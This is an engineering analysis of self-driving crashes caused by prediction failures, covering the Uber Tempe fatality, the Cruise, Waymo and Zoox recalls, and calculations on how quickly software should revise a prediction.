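*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) describes the crash as a badly handled trade-off between speed and accuracy. According to the paper, the sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was ahead, and the car did not resolve the conflict in time to brake safely. The software never settled on the right class for Herzberg, but it did not need to classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle to calculate that something was moving into the car's lane at 1.75 m/s.

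Keeping the object's history could have prevented the crash, even on a slower computer. If the prediction from 3.2 s before impact had taken another half second to reach the planner, the car would still have had 52 m left, 10 m more than it needed to stop within Uber's limits. A faster computer would not have helped, because the same rules would have produced the same wrong paths slightly earlier.

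The two failures also happened in different parts of the software. Prediction discarded useful information for about four seconds, and action suppression then delayed the response by another second. Extrapolation could not have corrected either failure, because it leaves an object with an estimated speed of zero in the same position, however accurately the software measures the delay.

### The other safeguards that failed

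The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement to test what its system would have done. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before the impact and started braking 1.4 s before it. In 17 of the simulations, braking avoided the collision because the slower car gave her time to leave its path. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 mph.

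The simulation assumed perfect sensors. The NTSB also states that Volvo's pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the warning would have sounded. But in a test by the British organization Thatcham Research, a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or hit it at a much lower speed. The factory system might therefore have prevented the crash, even though it would have reacted long after Uber's radar first detected the pedestrian.

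The last safeguard was the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 s before the impact and back up 1 s before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

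The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber had done little to counter this. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

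Uber could have anticipated that its cars would encounter people crossing away from crosswalks, a situation its software handled badly. The cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had encountered such crossings and been trained on them. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will have limitations, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from this one.

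The board named two further contributing factors. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona had not sufficiently supervised automated vehicle testing. The NTSB does not assess legal responsibility. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled a civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

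### Uber's changes and its simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with new software. The table lists the main technical changes.

| | At the time of the crash | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| History after a change of class | ignored | used for the prediction |
| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | no goal | possible goal of crossing |
| Action suppression | 1 s | none |
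| Hard braking when a crash is unavoidable | no | yes |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking | off | on |

Uber also returned to two operators per car, added a camera system that warned operators when they looked away from the road, and set up a safety department. Koopman (2018), an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, judged that the new approach to road testing seemed reasonable by the standards of the time. The company said it had also shortened the software's delay (Los Angeles Times, *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian*, 2018).

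Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the suppression. But its cars were by then driving no faster than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 m/s², a car can stop in 9 m from 25 mph and 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it can wait much longer before deciding whether a hazard is real. The result does not show how often the new software would brake needlessly on a faster road.

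Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the new software. According to the NTSB's technical document, the company reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at a distance of about 88 m, 4.5 s before impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started to brake more than 4 s before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

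The simulation tested all the changes together, including others that Uber had made in the meantime. Because the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian, the result does not show whether keeping the history would have been enough if her classification had kept changing. Uber could have tested this by running the old classifications through the new prediction software.

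## Three recalls over wrong predictions: Cruise, Waymo and Zoox

In Tempe, Uber's software discarded its record of how the pedestrian had moved. In three later cases, robotaxis from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox detected another vehicle clearly but predicted its movement wrongly. Each company then updated its software and filed a recall report with the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The companies owned all the affected cars, so no customer had to bring one in.

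| | Cruise | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | San Francisco | Phoenix | Las Vegas |
| Date of crash | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023 (two crashes) | 8 April 2025 |
| Other vehicle | articulated bus | towed pickup truck | car leaving a driveway |
| Injuries | none | none | none |
| Driving systems recalled | 300 | 444 | 270 |
| Time from crash to last update | 2 days | 32 days | 9 days |

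The companies wrote the recall reports themselves. They didn't include a second-by-second record like the NTSB's for the Tempe crash, so readers can only estimate how late each car reacted. They also didn't explain how the new software differs from the old.

### Cruise: a bus with a hidden front section

The bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of the Cruise car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the error could occur only if the software first detected both sections, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down close to the car.

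Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the software predicted the bus as two connected sections, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. This rule is sensible in a bend, where the front section shows where the rear will go next. But once the front was hidden, the software had no new measurements of it and assumed it was still moving forward with the traffic, so it predicted that the rear would keep moving too, although the sensors could detect the rear slowing down.

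Suppose the bus was driving at 8 m/s and began to brake at 2 m/s². After one second, its rear would be 1 m behind the predicted position and moving 2 m/s slower than predicted. After two seconds, it would be 4 m behind and 4 m/s slower. With the typical lidar error of 0.3 m from the earlier examples, the measured position would clearly differ from the prediction after about a second.

The visible rear also provided information about the hidden front, because the front of a bus cannot keep its speed while the rear slows down. A filter that tracks how the two sections' speeds are related would use each measurement of the rear to correct its estimate of the front. Autoware's position filter uses this kind of relationship to correct its estimate of the present position with an old measurement. Cruise's software apparently used the connection only to infer the visible rear's motion from the hidden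 front's.

The car braked but still hit the bus at about 10 mph (4.5 m/s). If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 6 m/s², the car needed another 1.7 m to stop. From an initial speed of 10 m/s, braking 0.17 s earlier would have avoided the collision. If the car was braking at only 3 m/s², it would have needed to start 0.33 s earlier. Cruise described the damage to its car as minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate.

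Cruise's cars met such buses every day and had driven more than a million miles without a human driver and without another collision of this kind. However, the faulty software had been in use for only ten weeks, so the cars drove some of those miles with older versions.

### Waymo: a truck that moved at an angle to its body

The tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight ahead in the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup several minutes later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither Waymo car had passengers, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports minor damage.

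The pickup was facing backwards, so its trailing wheels were the front ones, which steer, and they were turned to one side. If these wheels point 20° away from the line of the body, the pickup settles at 20° to the direction of travel, because only then can they roll straight ahead. With 4 m between the tow hook and these wheels, the trailing end travels 1.4 m to the side of the tow truck's path for as long as the tow truck drives straight.

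Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles but does not publish the path that its software predicted. Either of two common assumptions would have led to the dangerous error of predicting that the lane was about to clear. If the software assumed that vehicles move along the line of their body, it would have predicted that the pickup was moving forward and to the left, out of the Waymo car's lane. At 10 m/s and an angle of 20°, the pickup would move 3.4 m sideways in one second. If the software treated the pickup as a trailer, it would have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck.

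The measurements would have contradicted either prediction almost immediately. With the first assumption, the predicted position would be 1.7 m off after half a second. But prediction modules usually calculate a new path in every cycle from the latest measured position, so each new path starts in the right place and then has the same error. To detect the error, the software has to save its earlier predictions and compare them with what happened.

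A constant-velocity model that ignored the pickup's orientation would have predicted its path correctly. But using that model for all traffic would be a poor choice, because it mispredicts paths in bends, as it did on the TUM team's race recordings.

The recall report gives no figures for the Waymo cars' speeds when they hit the pickup, describing them only as "low relative speeds". At a closing speed of 2 m/s, for example, gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have prevented contact if it had started 1 m earlier. The second car made the same mistake minutes later, so the first crash was not caused by an unlucky measurement.

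### Zoox: a car that stopped halfway

An empty Zoox robotaxi was in the right lane when a car began to cross the road in front of it. The other driver seemed to be turning left across the robotaxi's side of the road, according to the report Zoox filed after the crash (Platform Aeronaut's copy, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). The robotaxi slowed and steered right to pass behind the car, but the driver stopped to let the robotaxi pass, leaving the car in its new path. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car, causing minor damage to both.

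NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The report describes a vehicle that edges out of a driveway and then stops, but Zoox said publicly that the car was "quickly approaching" the lane (James, 2025, *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*). The difference matters because a driver who edges forward is often waiting for a gap, so the software should have been less certain that the car would pull out.

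The crash report lists a speed of 11 mph without defining it. The robotaxi was probably driving much faster before it braked, because Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. If 11 mph was the speed at impact and the car was braking at 7 m/s², it needed another 1.7 m to stop. A car travelling at 40 mph covers that distance in about 0.1 s.

Zoox does not explain the 40 mph limit, but braking distance probably plays a part. At 6 m/s², a car needs 20 m to stop from 35 mph and 34 m from 45 mph, so a slower car has more room left when a prediction is wrong. Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, as a temporary remedy, it resumed them only where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. Operations on faster routes in Las Vegas could resume only with the new software.

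### Similar recalls in 2025 and 2026

The closest later case is Avride's recall of 223 self-driving cars in August 2026. The cars could swerve or change lanes without leaving enough room for a vehicle beside them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes this to inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence", but it does not say that the software mispredicted the other vehicle's path. Unlike the three earlier reports, it describes the remedy. The new software restricts sideways manoeuvres and prevents a lane change if it identifies a possible conflict.

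A second Zoox recall from May 2025 concerned a loss of tracking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a stopped robotaxi could drive off while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it.

Other recalls in 2026 involved the road rather than the movement of other vehicles. Waymo cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

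### Would fresher data have been enough?

A shorter perception delay would almost certainly not have helped in the Waymo case. The pickup's angle of travel had not changed, so newer measurements would have led to the same wrong prediction. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, cutting the delay by half a second would have gained only 1 m.

A delay 0.2 or 0.3 s shorter might have prevented the Cruise crash, because the car came close to stopping in time. But the software would still have ignored the bus's slowing rear section, and a bus that braked a little harder could have caused the same collision.

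Fresher data would have helped most in the Zoox case, because the prediction may have been reasonable until the other driver braked. Even so, braking takes time to show up in sensor data. If the other car was moving at 3 m/s and braked at 3 m/s², it would be only 0.3 m short of its predicted position after 0.45 s. A difference that small would be just as hard to measure with a faster computer, which shortens only the delay after the sensors capture the data.

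The probability the software assigns to a prediction also affects how quickly it should revise that prediction. The next table uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of an event as evidence arrives, to compare the possibility that the car continues at 3 m/s with the possibility that it brakes at 3 m/s². It assumes that the software measures the car's position ten times a second with a typical error of 0.3 m, and that each measurement happens to match the braking car's true position. The columns give the calculated probability that the car is stopping.

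| Initial probability of stopping | After 0.5 s | After 0.6 s | After 0.7 s | After 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 66% | 97% | over 99% |
| 1% | 3% | 15% | 78% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | under 1% | under 1% | 3% | 85% |

If the software initially gives stopping a probability of 0.01% instead of 10%, its prediction changes about 0.2 s later. At 40 mph, the robotaxi travels 3.6 m in that time, about twice the extra distance it seems to have needed. Overconfidence alone could therefore have caused the crash. If the software gave stopping a probability of zero, no measurement could change the prediction.

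### How soon to abandon a prediction

Software that abandons a prediction at the first deviation will often react to measurement noise. Suppose the software tracks 20 vehicles, measures each one's position ten times a second with a typical error of 0.3 m, and raises an alarm when one is too far behind its predicted position. The table shows how long the software would take to notice the braking bus in the Cruise example and how often noise alone would trigger an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

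| Alarm limit | Time to notice the bus braking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 0.77 s | 5 per second |
| 0.9 m | 0.95 s | one every 4 seconds |
| 1.2 m | 1.10 s | one every 3 minutes |
| 1.5 m | 1.22 s | one every 5 hours |

Raising the limit from 0.6 to 1.5 m removes nearly all the false alarms but delays the response by 0.45 s, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 4.5 m. Waiting for two deviations in a row can work better. With a limit of 0.9 m, this method would detect the bus braking after about 1.05 s and cause a false alarm only every 46 minutes. Real errors are harder to filter out this way, because a partly hidden vehicle can appear in the wrong place for several frames. An outlier test would lengthen the delay if it rejected the measurements that show the bus braking.

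Needless braking can injure people too. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. The four crashes behind the Cruise, Waymo and Zoox prediction recalls injured nobody. There are too few crashes here to show which error is more dangerous in general, but the injuries show why developers cannot simply make the software brake whenever it is uncertain.

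In two of these collisions, in April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles. In the first, the vehicle had braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it. In the second, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly from behind, and the software wrongly expected a collision, according to Zoox's chronology for NHTSA. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that the problem with cyclists could occur when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox initially argued that neither problem was a safety defect but filed a recall in March 2025, less than a month before the Las Vegas crash.

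The software can brake gently while the evidence is weak and harder as it grows, rather than either trusting a prediction fully or making an emergency stop. One of the model drivers in UN Regulation 157 brakes this way. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 18 m/s, a car is edging out 50 m ahead, and the software needs one second to tell whether that car will stop in its path. If the robotaxi holds its speed for that second, it is then 32 m from the car but needs 36 m to stop, given a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s². If it brakes at 2 m/s² during that second instead, it is 33 m away and needs only 29 m.

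Gentle braking also works if the other car pulls out, because it gives that car more time to clear the lane. Steering to pass behind the car works only if it keeps moving, so the robotaxi should not commit to steering until the measurements support it. Braking this way slows the ride past every driveway where a car is edging forward, even though most of those drivers will wait.
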